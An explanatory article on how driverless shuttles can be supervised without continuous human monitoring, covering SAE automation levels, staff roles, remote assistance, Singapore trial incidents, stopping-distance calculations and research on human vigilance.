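# Can driverless shuttles run safely without a person watching every command? Supervision by limits instead of continuous monitoring

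## What is a driverless shuttle, and which people look after it?

A driverless shuttle is a small passenger vehicle, usually electric, that drives itself on a fixed route or inside a small area mapped in advance. Operators run these shuttles on campuses, on private sites and in suburbs, mostly for short trips between a station or car park and people's destinations. Many have no steering wheel, but most services have kept a member of staff on board to watch the road and stop the vehicle if something goes wrong. It is still an open question, in engineering and in law, whether that person is needed.

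### The vehicle and its route

Strauß, Pinke and colleagues worked on driverless shuttles at Continental, a German supplier of car parts. Their paper, *A Pragmatic Approach to Safe Operation for Driverless Shuttles During Development*, describes a typical shuttle as holding about as many people as a small bus, with no steering wheel or brake pedal and a top speed of 20 km/h, roughly that of a cyclist. They built one prototype on an EZ10, a ten-passenger model from the French firm EasyMile, and replaced its steering, brakes, motors, batteries and main sensors, after which it could reach 30 km/h. Some shuttles look more like ordinary vehicles. Those run by the transport company ComfortDelGro in Punggol, a residential district of Singapore, have normal controls, and a member of staff drives one by hand to its first stop each morning, according to The Straits Times' *No hands on steering wheel,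 but fully alert*.

The operator picks a route to suit the vehicle. Mcity, a research partnership at the University of Michigan, put two shuttles from the French maker Navya into service in June 2018. It looked for a loop of about a mile where other traffic would stay at or below 25 mph and no slope was steeper than 10 per cent. The shuttles drove no faster than 12 mph (19 km/h). Staff stopped the service in bad weather once the windscreen wipers had to run continuously.

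Before the shuttles could run on new streets, staff drove a mapping system slowly around the loop, in the evening or at night and with a police escort. They had to update the map whenever construction changed the road. In service, each shuttle used satellite signals, corrected by a ground station, to work out its position to within 1 or 2 cm. It detected obstacles mainly with lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light. Shuttles that must obey traffic lights also need cameras.

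A robotaxi uses much the same technology as a driverless shuttle, but its passengers choose where to get in and out, so it has to handle all the streets in a service area rather than one route or a few. *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a vocabulary published by the engineering association SAE International, includes examples of both services. One vehicle takes ride-hailing customers around a bounded area, and another picks people up along a specific route on a corporate campus. Robotaxis meet more kinds of road and junction than a campus shuttle does, usually at higher speeds, so their safety record applies only partly to shuttles.

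Driverless metros and airport people movers are much older than driverless shuttles, but their record is only limited evidence of whether shuttles can run safely. SAE International points out that driverless airport vehicles have run for decades on enclosed courses, where full automation is far easier because barriers keep everyone else out and the weather hardly matters. A shuttle also follows a fixed course, but a child or a delivery van can get in its way.

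### One trip through the control loop

A shuttle is pulling away from a campus stop. A van is parked on the right, with a pedestrian crossing just beyond it.

The sensors measure the vehicle's surroundings, and software sorts the measurements into objects: the van, a cyclist ahead, two people on the pavement. The software also matches the vehicle's position against the stored map, which gives the lane, the crossing and the speed limit for this stretch. It then predicts where each moving object will be over the next few seconds. One of the pedestrians might step out from behind the van, so the planning software selects a manoeuvre (keep the lane, slow down, be ready to stop at the crossing) and works out a path and a speed. Control algorithms turn these into a steering angle and a braking or motor force, which they send as commands to the steering, brakes and motors.

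The loop then repeats many times a second, and each new command replaces the last within a fraction of a second. As an illustration, a shuttle that issued ten commands a second would issue 6,000 on a ten-minute trip.

Machines already check these commands. In the Continental prototype, one computer handled detection, prediction and planning and calculated the commands, and a separate control unit checked them before they reached the steering and brakes. If it found an error, it discarded the command and sent one to brake and steer straight instead. The brake system also checked the timing and values of what it received, and could stop the shuttle by itself. A further check compared the actual steering angle with the requested one. Strauß and colleagues added it because they calculated that if the steering turns on its own, the shuttle can be 1.5 metres off its path within 0.7 seconds, before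 a person on board could react.

So where in this loop could a person stand?

One option is for a person to approve each command before it takes effect. Nobody can approve individual steering commands as fast as the loop produces them, but approving rare decisions is practical. SAE International gives the example of a vehicle that stops for an object in its lane. A remote person looks through the vehicle's cameras, sees that the object is an empty bag, and tells the vehicle to proceed. The person has approved driving over the bag while leaving the steering to the software.

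A person can also watch the shuttle drive itself and override it when necessary. Continental's engineers designed their prototype this way and gave commands from the person on board priority over all others.

A person can supervise a shuttle by setting the limits within which its software may choose commands. The Continental team lowered the shuttle's speed on stretches where parked cars could hide a pedestrian. It also set minimum distances to objects, which it calculated from the time that the person on board needs to notice a hazard, decide and act. Mcity judged that its shuttles' sensors could work in a wide range of conditions, but it ruled out snow and heavy rain so that the person on board would always have a good view of the road. In both cases, some of the limits were set to suit the person on board. An operator that removes that person has to work out the limits again from what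 the shuttle can do alone.

Finally, a person can review the shuttle's commands afterwards. The Continental prototype saved a recording of at least the last sixty seconds whenever one of its checks failed, and engineers and safety experts went through it together. In Punggol, the staff on board note abrupt braking, sharp turns and hesitation in front of oncoming traffic, and report them to the engineers after the ride. These reviews come too late to help the trip in question, but they may well improve later ones.

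Most services use several of these positions at once, and there are several levels of supervision between watching constantly and not watching at all.

### What Level 4 means, and what it leaves open

SAE International defines the automated driving system, or ADS, as the hardware and software on the vehicle that does all the driving while it is switched on. The driving task consists of steering, braking, accelerating, watching the road and responding to it. It does not include choosing the destination or departure time, so a dispatcher who sends a shuttle out at nine o'clock is not driving.

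The operational design domain, or ODD, is the set of conditions, such as roads, speeds, weather and light, for which the manufacturer designed the ADS. In one SAE example, a vehicle may run only on a particular military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 mph. For a campus shuttle, the ODD might be a single loop in dry weather.

When a trip cannot or should not continue, because a part has failed or conditions have moved outside the ODD, the shuttle needs to reach a stable, stopped state called the minimal risk condition. It may stop in its lane or pull out of traffic first. Some risk can remain, for example to the people in and behind a shuttle stopped in a live lane.

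SAE International sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 to 5, and driverless shuttles are meant to reach Level 4. At Level 3, the ADS does the whole driving task within its ODD, but a person must be ready to take over when alerted. At Level 4, the ADS also handles failures, bringing the vehicle to a minimal risk condition without anybody's help. Level 5 has no ODD limits. The new edition of SAE's vocabulary, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026), summarizes Level 4 as automated driving under defined conditions "with human driving not needed to mitigate risk", but warns that these short descriptors are not the definitions.

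Under the 2021 edition, nobody needs to supervise a Level 4 system while it is switched on. But the level describes what the manufacturer set out to build. SAE International is explicit that no test or set of tests can conclusively establish a system's level, and that a system designed for Level 4 keeps that label on a test vehicle where a test driver must supervise it and step in. A shuttle can therefore be classified as Level 4 and still need constant watching in practice. *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language gloss on the SAE terms, describes the level and the ODD together as a promise that the developer makes to the public, but somebody still has to check whether the developer has kept that promise.

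The same gloss includes an everyday test, "If you're expected to pay attention, you're still driving". The test is meant for people in ordinary cars and is simpler than the SAE vocabulary, but it also helps describe existing shuttle services. The staff member in Punggol sits with his hands off the wheel but must be ready to take it at any moment, so he has to pay attention like a driver even when he isn't steering.

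### The staff

A safety operator rides on board to watch the driving and take over or stop the vehicle. The Straits Times reports that ComfortDelGro's safety operators train for three weeks in Guangzhou before they start, and must also be able to fix minor technical faults. At Mcity, which called them safety conductors, recruits completed at least seven two-hour sessions on a closed test track, then an examination, then two weeks on the route. They learned to steer the shuttle manually with a hand-held unit around obstacles it could not get past by itself. Shifts lasted about four hours, with three hours on the route, because people who are "mentally driving" get tired or bored.

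A passenger attendant looks after the people in the vehicle and has no part in the driving. The attendant checks seat belts, helps people board and answers questions. In Punggol, a member of staff had to deal with a family that insisted on bringing a small child aboard without a booster seat. In many services the safety operator also does this work, so the two jobs are easy to confuse. A shuttle with a uniformed employee on board may have nobody watching the road, and whoever runs the service may still want an attendant when a safety operator is no longer needed.

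The remote supervisor works in a control centre and is responsible for one or more shuttles. At ComfortDelGro, a fleet manager in this position oversees five vehicles and 12 safety operators. Singapore still requires a safety operator in each vehicle, so this ratio is little evidence of how many shuttles one person could supervise alone. Grab, the other company that runs shuttles in Punggol, has a safety operator supervisor who has already qualified to manage several vehicles from an operations centre, to prepare for when that requirement ends. The title "remote supervisor" can apply to someone who watches video from the shuttles all the time or to someone who does other work until an alarm or a request comes in.

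Answering those requests is now a job with its own training. In August 2026 the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC), an industry programme, published voluntary guidance for people who give remote assistance, which means providing information, advice or permission from a distance while the ADS keeps driving. The guidance (AVSC, 2026) covers what assistants should learn, how employers should assess and retrain them, and how to design their screens. It does not specify whether anyone has to watch between requests.

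Field technicians go to the vehicle to repair it, tow it or drive it away, since a shuttle that has stopped itself safely still blocks a lane or strands its passengers. SAE International counts repair, maintenance and breakdown response as ordinary parts of running a fleet, along with checking before each period of service that the vehicles are fit to go out. Where a safety operator is on board, that person does part of this work. Mcity's conductors, for example, started up the shuttle, drove a test lap each day before they let anyone on, and shut it down afterwards.

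Finally, a manager or committee approves the route and the limits, perhaps without ever seeing a shuttle move. At the University of Michigan, a faculty committee reviewed the test-track results before the shuttles went onto the campus loop. Staff then tested the shuttles there for several weeks, and the conductors practised, before any passengers boarded. At Continental, the team divided a planned route into short segments and listed the manoeuvres the shuttle would need and the road users it would meet in each. Engineers looked for hazards in each segment and chose a remedy for each hazard, such as a lower speed or an instruction to the safety operator. People who do this work rule out many commands before the shuttle leaves the depot, though they never send a steering command themselves.

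Of these jobs, only the safety operator's is defined by watching the driving continuously. BSI (2023), the British national standards body, records in its vocabulary that the Law Commissions, the official advisers on law reform, extended the definition of "self-driving". Under the extended definition, the vehicle must drive safely and legally even if no individual is monitoring the road, the vehicle or the way it drives. The question for a shuttle service is which of these staff, if any, must watch the driving continuously for the service to be safe.

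## What kinds of supervision fall short of continuous monitoring?

Staff can supervise a driverless shuttle without watching it continuously. A control room operator might check each shuttle every few minutes, or only when an alarm sounds. Another employee might only read the shuttle's logs the next morning. People call all of these "monitoring" or "oversight", and it is often unclear whether they mean how often a person checks the shuttle or how much that person can change.

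### Looking and changing

A person can watch a shuttle continuously, check it at intervals, look when something alerts them, or look only afterwards. In *Remote operation of Connected and Automated Vehicles*, a report from the British transport research company TRL, Kalaiyarasan, Simpson and colleagues (2021) use "remote monitoring" for both intermittent checks that a vehicle is working correctly and continuous watching by someone ready to step in. They add that one person may monitor several vehicles, and several people may monitor the same one.

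What the person can change varies just as much. It may be a single command (brake now), a manoeuvre (go round the van), a limit (no faster than 10 km/h past the school this week) or whether the shuttle runs at all.

A person who watches a shuttle closely may still have little control over it. *Remote Assistance or Remote Driving* (Hans and Walter, 2025) describes a form of remote monitoring in which a person observes the driving in real time but can influence it only indirectly and cannot take over any of it. By contrast, a manager who lowers the speed limit on one street affects thousands of later commands without watching any shuttle.

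Remote viewing can occasionally affect the ADS. *Automated road transport systems* (2024), a non-binding paper on method from the French Ministry for Transportation, considers a remote staff member who turns or zooms a camera that the ADS also uses. This changes what the ADS can detect, perhaps in the middle of a manoeuvre. The ministry suggests allowing this only while the vehicle is stationary, or giving staff separate cameras. Manufacturers did not consider such functions ready for use at the time.

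### Where the distinction comes from

The American engineer Thomas Sheridan, who studied how people work with robots and other automatic machines, called one arrangement supervisory control. In his strict definition, a computer runs the control loop through its own sensors and motors, while a person programs it from time to time and continually receives information from it. Envelope supervision requires less monitoring. Staff set the limits and respond to alarms and requests, but nobody has to follow the driving between those events.

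Sheridan divided the supervisor's work into planning, programming, monitoring, diagnosing problems, intervening and learning from experience. For a shuttle, planning and programming mostly happen before the trip, and learning happens after it. Diagnosing and intervening begin once something has gone wrong. Only monitoring requires attention while the shuttle is driving normally, so an organization that gives up continuous monitoring still needs someone to do the other five tasks.

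In 1978 Sheridan and William Verplank also proposed a scale of ten levels, from fully manual work to full automation. A single scale can't describe a machine that does one part of a task alone and leaves another part to a person. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) addresses this by dividing a task into four stages that can each be automated to a different degree: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A shuttle might do all its own sensing and steering but wait for a person to decide when it may enter a junction. Parasuraman and colleagues also warned that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". When software takes over the steering, the person on board has to notice when the software is about to make a mistake.

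Aviation researchers distinguish between management by consent, where the automation cannot act until the pilot explicitly agrees, and management by exception, where it acts by itself and the pilot steps in only when necessary. The 206 airline pilots surveyed in *Automation management strategies* strongly preferred management by consent, mostly because it kept them in control. They moved towards management by exception when time was short, their workload was high or the task was less critical. Of these pilots, 78.2 per cent said that automation had surprised them at some point.

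The survey measured pilots' preferences rather than safety. Still, even pilots who want to approve everything will give this up under time pressure, which is relevant to shuttles because their steering and braking commands come many times a second. Under management by exception, however, supervisors can rarely prove that an early intervention was necessary, and they may act too late if they wait for proof.

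### Five ways to supervise a shuttle

The table below lists five arrangements, starting with the one that demands the most looking.

| Arrangement | When the person looks | What the person can change |
|---|---|---|
| Approving each command | Before every action | That action |
| Watching with a stop button | Always | Whether the shuttle keeps moving |
| Watching a fleet display | At intervals, and when an alarm sounds | Whether a shuttle keeps moving, and who examines it more closely |
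| Answering requests | When the shuttle sends one | One manoeuvre, or how the ADS interprets one object |
| Setting and auditing limits | Before and after trips | The limits, and whether the service runs |

The people who set limits watch the moving shuttle the least but have the broadest influence on how it drives. The arrangements also differ in what a person has to notice without a prompt from the vehicle or anyone else.

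**Approving each command** is practical for a person only for larger decisions. In *Control Center Framework for Teleoperation Support of Automated Vehicles on Public Roads*, Wolf, Krauss and colleagues (2025) used training documents, interviews and route visits to study what safety drivers do at two locations. One author works for the shuttle maker EasyMile. The safety drivers' tasks included checking that junctions and pedestrian crossings were clear and then letting the vehicle go.

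A safety driver who clears a vehicle to enter a junction must notice every hazard, such as a cyclist coming fast from the left. If the driver misses the cyclist, the vehicle may enter anyway. Wolf and colleagues class these vehicles as Level 2, which requires a person to supervise the driving throughout, and expect Level 4 vehicles to handle junctions themselves.

**Watching with a stop button.** The safety operators in Punggol work this way. A person in a control room who watches live video from one shuttle, ready to press an emergency stop button, has much the same task. Both must notice any hazard the ADS has missed, and any odd behaviour by the shuttle, early enough to act. Kalaiyarasan and colleagues treat this as a safety-critical role that requires continual oversight, even if the stop button is the person's only control. This is full continuous monitoring, and the remaining arrangements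 in the table all fall short of it.

**Watching a fleet display.** A fleet display might show six shuttles as dots on a map, along with their speed, battery charge and delay. The person watching it has to notice irregularities, such as a dot that hasn't moved for two minutes with no stop nearby, but could not notice a pedestrian stepping off the kerb.

Wolf and colleagues give a fleet manager the job of looking for unexpected behaviour or strange readings that the vehicles have not reported. The fleet manager asks a remote operator, who deals with a single vehicle at a time, to take a closer look. The fleet manager could perhaps also order a shuttle to stop, but the researchers are uncertain whether someone watching a whole fleet would understand one vehicle's situation well enough.

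An alarm lets staff rely partly on other people to notice problems. The French Ministry for Transportation describes a passenger safety stop button from a draft decree on urban shuttles. When a passenger presses it, the control centre receives an alert that identifies the vehicle. If the shuttle is at a station or just leaving one, it stops immediately. Anywhere else, it stops as soon as it can carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre, and within 30 seconds at most. Staff can cancel the stop by acknowledging the alert in time.

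This is management by exception, with stopping as the default. If the person in the control centre is busy or has left the desk, the shuttle still stops. An alarm that had no effect until somebody responded would depend far more on that person's attention.

A remote supervisor can respond only when a shuttle asks for help. For example, a shuttle might stop in front of a dark patch on the road that it cannot identify and send pictures to the control centre. The supervisor does not have to spot the problem, and has to judge only this one scene. The shuttle can stay stopped while the supervisor works out whether the patch is a shadow or a hole, which may take half a minute.

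Kalaiyarasan and colleagues say that help of this kind should not be time-critical or safety-critical, and so should not require an instant response. This is a useful test of any service described as working by request. If a shuttle will hit something unless a person answers within two seconds, the service depends on somebody watching.

Hans and Walter, one of whom works for the remote-driving company Vay, consider it a drawback of remote assistance that the vehicle generally has to stop before anyone can help. They were writing about lorries that drive mainly on motorways, where an unplanned stop can disrupt other traffic. Stopping is less of a problem for a slow shuttle, and it means nobody needs to have been watching the shuttle drive beforehand.

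The more serious weakness is that the shuttle must detect when it needs help. If the ADS misclassifies a child as a shadow with high confidence, it will not request help. A supervisor who waits for requests then has no chance to catch an error that continuous monitoring might have caught. An operator that relies on requests therefore needs evidence about how often the ADS makes errors it does not detect.

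**Setting and auditing limits.** An engineer might lower the shuttle's speed limit beside a row of parked cars, then check the records a month later for hard braking there. The engineer doesn't have to watch the shuttle as it drives, but someone does have to notice slower changes, such as a new building site, a hedge that has grown across a sign, or a gradual rise in near misses.

Adjusting alarm settings is another kind of supervision that falls short of continuous monitoring. The French Ministry for Transportation discusses people who change how many alerts a system sends in a given time, or which alert comes first when several overlap, perhaps because staff have too much to deal with. It regards this as something like a system update, since nobody does it in real time in response to a vehicle. That classification seems right, but the changes greatly affect supervision, because whoever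 raises an alarm threshold decides which events the person at the fleet display will never hear about. An audit ought to cover that decision as well as the speed limits.

Envelope supervision usually combines the last three arrangements, and the same trip may also include some continuous monitoring. In Wolf and colleagues' procedure, a remote operator connects to the vehicle, switches on the ADS and authorizes it to depart. The operator watches the vehicle as it drives and can end the connection at any time. After that, the vehicle is in what the researchers call unmonitored automated driving, although it keeps sending data such as its position. They want this to be the normal state for the whole fleet, with only the fleet manager supervising.

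A remote operator starts watching again if the fleet manager sees something strange, the ADS requests it in a complex situation, or the vehicle carries out a minimal risk manoeuvre. Staff can therefore watch continuously only during the parts of a trip that need it. But the procedure assumes the vehicle always reaches its minimal risk condition safely. The researchers developed it from the literature and meetings with experts, and say that it still needs testing in real operation. Until someone tests that assumption for a particular shuttle, it is hard to say how safe the shuttle is while nobody is watching it.

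### What to call remote help

Standards and researchers have their own names for what remote staff do, and the names don't always indicate whether anyone is watching. In SAE International's 2021 vocabulary, remote assistance is "event-driven", meaning that a person helps the vehicle continue its trip when the automated driving system (ADS) encounters a situation it cannot manage. Remote driving means performing some or all of the driving task in real time, including steering, braking, accelerating and changing gear, and it also covers taking over when the ADS fails.

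*Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles* (Shi, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) notes that SAE International allows a remote driver to be inside the vehicle, provided they are not in the driver's seat and do not use the built-in controls. A staff member who stands in the cabin and steers with a hand-held unit, as the conductors at Mcity learned to do, might therefore count as a remote driver. Other bodies, including BSI, require a remote driver to be outside the vehicle.

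Wolf and colleagues define remote intervention as directly influencing the vehicle's movement, status or visibility to others without driving it or cooperating with the ADS. The operator might release a stopped shuttle, order it to stop safely, switch off the ADS or sound the horn. The researchers exclude steering and using the indicators, which they classify as remote driving.

How a paper classifies an order to stop may reveal little about how closely someone is watching the shuttle. Kalaiyarasan and colleagues classify the emergency stop as "remote control", which by their definition includes continual oversight. Wolf and colleagues classify it the same way but suggest that a fleet manager who is not watching any one vehicle closely might also order the stop. Shi and colleagues count deactivating a vehicle because of a defect as remote assistance. The action is similar in all three cases,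 so anyone assessing a service has to ask separately how the person would learn that the shuttle should stop.

#### Sense, plan, act

In a June 2026 paper, Shi and colleagues offer a clearer way to separate assistance from driving. They group the steps of the control loop into three stages: Sense (everything up to prediction), Plan (choosing the manoeuvre, path and speed) and Act (controlling the vehicle's motion). They then look at which stage the remote person's information enters.

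Suppose a shuttle has stopped behind some cardboard. If the remote supervisor tells it that the object is cardboard, the information enters at the Sense stage. If the supervisor suggests passing on the left, the suggestion enters at the Plan stage. In both cases the automated driving system (ADS) still does the driving, so the supervisor is giving remote assistance. If the supervisor sends a steering angle straight to the controller, the command enters at the Act stage, and the supervisor is driving.

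Under this scheme, the equipment on the desk does not affect how the work is classified. One workstation described in the paper has a steering wheel and pedals, which a person uses to show that an object is harmless by "driving" over it. This is still remote assistance as long as the vehicle's software uses the input only as information about the object. A photograph of a control room with steering wheels is therefore poor evidence that people there are driving the vehicles.

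The scheme also helps show when somebody has to watch. A remote driver has to watch the whole time, but Shi and colleagues do not consider remote monitoring mandatory while a shuttle stays inside its ODD, because the ADS can be relied on to avoid collisions. They consider it mandatory when a remote assistant sends the vehicle somewhere it would not have gone on its own information, and so outside its ODD. Their example is an assistant who tells a vehicle that an area is drivable although the vehicle has detected an object there. The vehicle may then ignore the object, so its collision avoidance no longer gives full protection.

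A single piece of advice can create a temporary duty to watch. Someone who tells a shuttle to drive over what looks like an empty bag should keep watching until the shuttle is past it. The researchers present this as an implication of their framework, not as a general operating rule, but the reasoning is persuasive.

They also don't treat monitoring as a separate kind of remote operation because, they argue, people can monitor effectively only if they know what they should detect or react to. If an operator tells its staff only to "keep an eye on" twelve screens, they can't do the task well.

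#### Instructions and commands

French law uses "remote intervention" more broadly than Wolf and colleagues do. The legal term covers switching the system on or off; ordering, changing or interrupting a manoeuvre; approving a manoeuvre the system has proposed; and changing the route or stops.

The French Ministry for Transportation distinguishes this kind of instruction from a "pure command". A pure command to brake or turn would leave the automated driving system (ADS) no choice about when or how to act. The ADS must take an instruction into account and carry it out while keeping people safe, and it remains responsible for the manoeuvre. For example, if a remote supervisor instructs a shuttle to pull in beyond the next crossing, the ADS still waits for the people on the crossing, lets a cyclist pass and chooses how to brake.

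A mistaken instruction must therefore still pass the vehicle's checks. Shi and colleagues note that German law similarly requires the vehicle to verify a manoeuvre that the remote supervisor suggests, and allows it to refuse if the manoeuvre could put somebody at risk. This protection depends on the vehicle's own detection, so it is weakest in the cases just described, where a person tells the ADS that its detection is wrong.

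The ministry's paper also separates decisions by how fast they have to be made. Steering to stay in lane or braking for a sudden hazard happens within milliseconds. Choosing a lane or deciding to overtake takes seconds. Planning a trip or a timetable takes longer, which the ministry defines as more than about ten or twenty seconds. The paper places remote intervention mainly among the decisions that take seconds. Ten seconds' warning gives a vehicle travelling at 30 to 50 km/h roughly 100 metres of road, and a shuttle at 20 km/h about 56 metres.

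Turning a shuttle off its route because of a hazard ahead would count as remote intervention, while skipping a stop because nobody wants to use it would be a commercial decision, even if the same person makes both decisions from the same desk.

### "Continuously monitored" and "always available"

A company can truthfully say that its shuttles are continuously monitored when no person is watching them. An ADS continuously monitors its surroundings as part of driving, and other software may check battery charge, brakes and connection quality every second. Even in the unmonitored state that Wolf and colleagues describe, the vehicle continuously transmits its status. Software may be better than people at spotting a falling battery voltage, because boredom doesn't affect its checks, but it cannot provide an independent human view of the road. A claim of continuous monitoring means little unless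 the company says who or what is monitoring and what they are looking for.

A supervisor can always be available without monitoring continuously. A doctor on call, for example, has to answer the telephone at night but does not stay at the patient's bedside. The technical supervisor in Germany has a comparable role. Shi and colleagues explain that this person generally has to act when the vehicle requests support, but is not required to monitor it continuously.

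Showing that a supervisor is available also takes different evidence from showing that they are watching. A shuttle service can check availability by measuring how long requests wait for an answer and how often the connection fails, but these measurements don't show whether the supervisor would have noticed a hazard without being told. A supervisor who is supposed to be always available will also sometimes be absent. According to the French Ministry for Transportation, the European rules for approving fully automated vehicles list the remote operator's absence among the problems that assessment scenarios should include.

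## Why not have a person watch every steering and braking command?

The main argument for continuous monitoring is that a person can notice a failure that the shuttle does not, such as the ADS mistaking a child for a shadow. It is a good argument because eyes and lidar fail for different reasons, so they are less likely to miss the same thing. It is weaker when the person is in a control room and sees only what the shuttle's own cameras send.

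Martelaro, Fox and colleagues (2022), in *How to Make Sense of Bus Transit Automation?*, argue that an experienced bus driver can predict some hazards before anyone can see them. They want trained people to keep monitoring automated buses and vans, and they cite a US government hazard analysis, which found that a skilled driver offset many of the risks of automating a bus. But that analysis covered only Levels 0 to 2, where the driver is still driving, so it is little help in judging a Level 4 shuttle.

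### What safety operators catch

In 2026, Sarah Ahmad, a safety operator on Grab's shuttles in Punggol, Singapore, said she has to be more alert than when she is driving, because she doesn't know whether the vehicle is about to stop or move. In CNA's *Autonomous vehicle safety operators debunk misconceptions*, she compared herself to a driving instructor with a student at the wheel.

She once had to take over at some road works because the ADS could not interpret a traffic marshal's gesture waving the vehicle past, and the vehicle did not move. Another time she reported that the vehicle braked too harshly for a red light, and the developers made it approach lights a little more slowly. Sherman Seng, a ComfortDelGro operator, had to wait when a chicken stopped in front of his vehicle.

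These contributions are useful, but none required anyone to watch the road continuously. The vehicle at the road works had already stopped, and a remote supervisor could have answered a request for help. Engineers could find harsh braking in the vehicle's records.

The safety operator's report of 31 October 2026 is harder to replace. A ComfortDelGro shuttle stopped inside a yellow box, an area that drivers must keep clear, and the company changed the software after the operator reported it, according to The Straits Times' *What happened in the 7 incidents involving self-driving vehicles since July 2026* (2026). An ADS that stops in the wrong place without detecting its mistake may leave nothing in the records to prompt a search. Even so, the operator noticed and reported the error but did not prevent it.

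Five days later, an operator did act in time, and nobody was hurt. A Grab vehicle testing a new route began a left turn when its light turned green. A woman and a girl were standing at the crossing, and the girl started to walk. The vehicle braked and steered slightly to the right, and the safety operator braked harder and steered further away from her.

In the first account from the Land Transport Authority (LTA), Singapore's road transport regulator, the vehicle began braking and the operator then took control (CNA, *LTA directs Grab to pause some AV testing after near miss*). By December, the LTA was saying that the two responses happened at around the same time. In both accounts, the vehicle had detected the pedestrians and was tracking them, so the operator was not making up for a failure to detect them. The operator's extra braking and steering gave the girl more room, but the published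 facts don't show whether the vehicle would have missed her anyway.

#### When the person is wrong

An operator can also turn a safe manoeuvre into a crash. On 17 January 2026, a ComfortDelGro shuttle with no passengers started to change lanes. The safety operator could see no reason for this and took manual control, but could not complete the manoeuvre in time, and the shuttle hit the road divider. LTA (2026) reported that, according to a simulation, the shuttle would probably have finished the manoeuvre safely if the operator had not intervened.

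The shuttle had responded correctly to an object on the road, according to The Straits Times' *ComfortDelGro rolls out invitational rides on its autonomous shuttle service in Punggol* (2026). ComfortDelGro stopped operations for about two weeks and put all its safety operators through a week-long refresher course. It also began monitoring the operators' behaviour more closely.

The operator was watching, noticed something odd and acted on it, as the job requires. Singapore already required companies to plan for such moments. In *Strengthening Safety and Handover Protocols for Deployment of Self-Driving Shuttle Buses*, a reply he gave as acting transport minister, Siow explains that companies must submit the conditions in which their staff have to take over or brake. But an operator with half a second to react can't learn from a written rule why the vehicle is changing lanes.

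#### How often people intervene

Companies publish little about manual interventions. ComfortDelGro said in June 2026 that these were declining as its system adapted to local conditions, but it gave no figure (The Straits Times, *ComfortDelGro serves over 1,500 riders in Punggol AV trial*).

The LTA published its first quarterly report on automated vehicles in December 2026. Thirty vehicles, 24 of them for passengers, drove about 189,300 km autonomously between January and September without being in a crash that injured anyone, according to CNA's *Seven autonomous vehicle incidents flagged in LTA’s first report*. The LTA report described three incidents in the 98,700 km driven in the third quarter, or about one per 33,000 km. In two of them, another driver rear-ended the automated vehicle, and the authorities did not blame the automated vehicle.

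This is a decent record for a small fleet, but the vehicles and their safety operators achieved it together. If an operator prevented a collision by braking early, that event might not appear among the incidents.

A count of interventions would help only partly, because the takeover of 17 January would add as much to the total as one that saved somebody's life. To find out what operators contribute, a company would have to simulate what the shuttle would have done without each intervention, as was done after the January crash, and publish all the results.

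### How far the shuttle travels before a person can brake

The figures in this section are illustrative. Suppose a shuttle's software issues 20 steering and braking commands a second, or 72,000 an hour. A person who needs 1.5 seconds to react would be about 30 commands behind, so they could not approve the commands one by one.

Nobody seriously proposes that, of course. A safety operator watches how the shuttle moves and brakes when it looks wrong, so the fairer test is how quickly a person can stop it. The stopping distance is the distance the shuttle covers before the brakes act, plus the distance it covers while braking:

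d = v × t + v² / (2a)

Here v is the speed in metres per second, t is the time from when the hazard appears to when braking starts, and a is the deceleration in metres per second squared.

A shuttle travelling at 20 km/h (5.6 m/s) and decelerating at 3 m/s² takes 5.1 m to stop once braking begins, whether the ADS or a person starts it. This example assumes that the ADS reacts in 0.3 seconds and an alert person in 1.5 seconds. For a person in a control centre, it also assumes delays of 0.14 seconds each for the video to arrive and the braking command to travel back.

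| Who brakes | Time before braking | Distance before braking | Total stopping distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADS | 0.3 s | 1.7 m | 6.8 m |
| Person on board | 1.5 s | 8.3 m | 13.5 m |
| Person in a control centre | 1.78 s | 9.9 m | 15.0 m |

If a pedestrian steps out 10 m ahead, the ADS stops the shuttle with about three metres to spare. The person on board starts braking with less than two metres left, and the shuttle hits the pedestrian at about 16 km/h. The person in the control centre has barely begun to brake when the shuttle hits the pedestrian at almost full speed. Network delay accounts for only 1.6 m of the difference. Most of it comes from human reaction time, so a faster connection would help little.

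Steering faults can leave even less time, which is why Continental's engineers gave them to an automatic check.

The comparison favours the ADS because its 0.3 seconds applies only if it detects the pedestrian. If it never does, it never brakes, and a person who can stop the shuttle in 15 m is much better than no backup. But at 20 km/h the shuttle travels 15 m in 2.7 seconds, so the person in the control centre can prevent a collision only if the hazard is visible at least that early and the person is looking at it. Driving more slowly shortens all three distances, which is one reason to base speed limits on stopping distance.

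### How long people can keep watching

The 1.5 seconds also depended on the person paying attention. Psychologists have known since the 1940s that this is hard to do when very little happens.

The British psychologist Norman Mackworth wanted to know why wartime radar operators missed faint echoes on their screens. He had volunteers spend two hours watching a pointer move round a blank dial in small, regular jumps, one each second. Twelve times in each half-hour, the pointer jumped twice the usual distance, and the volunteer had to press a key. Volunteers missed roughly 15 per cent of the double jumps in the first half-hour and about a quarter or more in each half-hour after that.

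A street is more interesting to watch than a blank dial, so a safety operator may stay attentive for longer than Mackworth's volunteers did. But the volunteers had something to detect every two or three minutes, while a good shuttle might go for days without making a dangerous mistake.

In her 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation", Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable at it, then ask those same people to watch whether the machine is doing it properly. She argued that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Watching also gives operators no practice at the task itself, yet they have to take over when it is most difficult.

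Later research on cars and aircraft supports much of this. Martelaro and colleagues summarize 2016 work by Funkhouser and Drews, which found that the longer people had been disengaged from driving, the longer they took to react, whether or not they had been mentally occupied in the meantime. Other studies in their review found that pilots' manual skills can decline when they use automation, and that pilots whose minds had wandered from the flight had more trouble with complex tasks when the automation degraded.

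The review also describes "automation surprise", where a system does something its operator didn't expect, and "mode error", where the operator doesn't know which mode the system is in. The lane change in Punggol in January looks like a clear case of automation surprise. None of these studies measured people in shuttles, but there is no obvious reason why shuttle staff would be immune.

Martelaro and colleagues point out that people on the road have to respond within seconds, while pilots often have minutes. They also describe a 2009 crash in Washington, DC, in which a train ran into the back of a stopped one because the automated control system had indicated a clear track. The operator was on board and tried to intervene, but too late, and was among the nine people who died.

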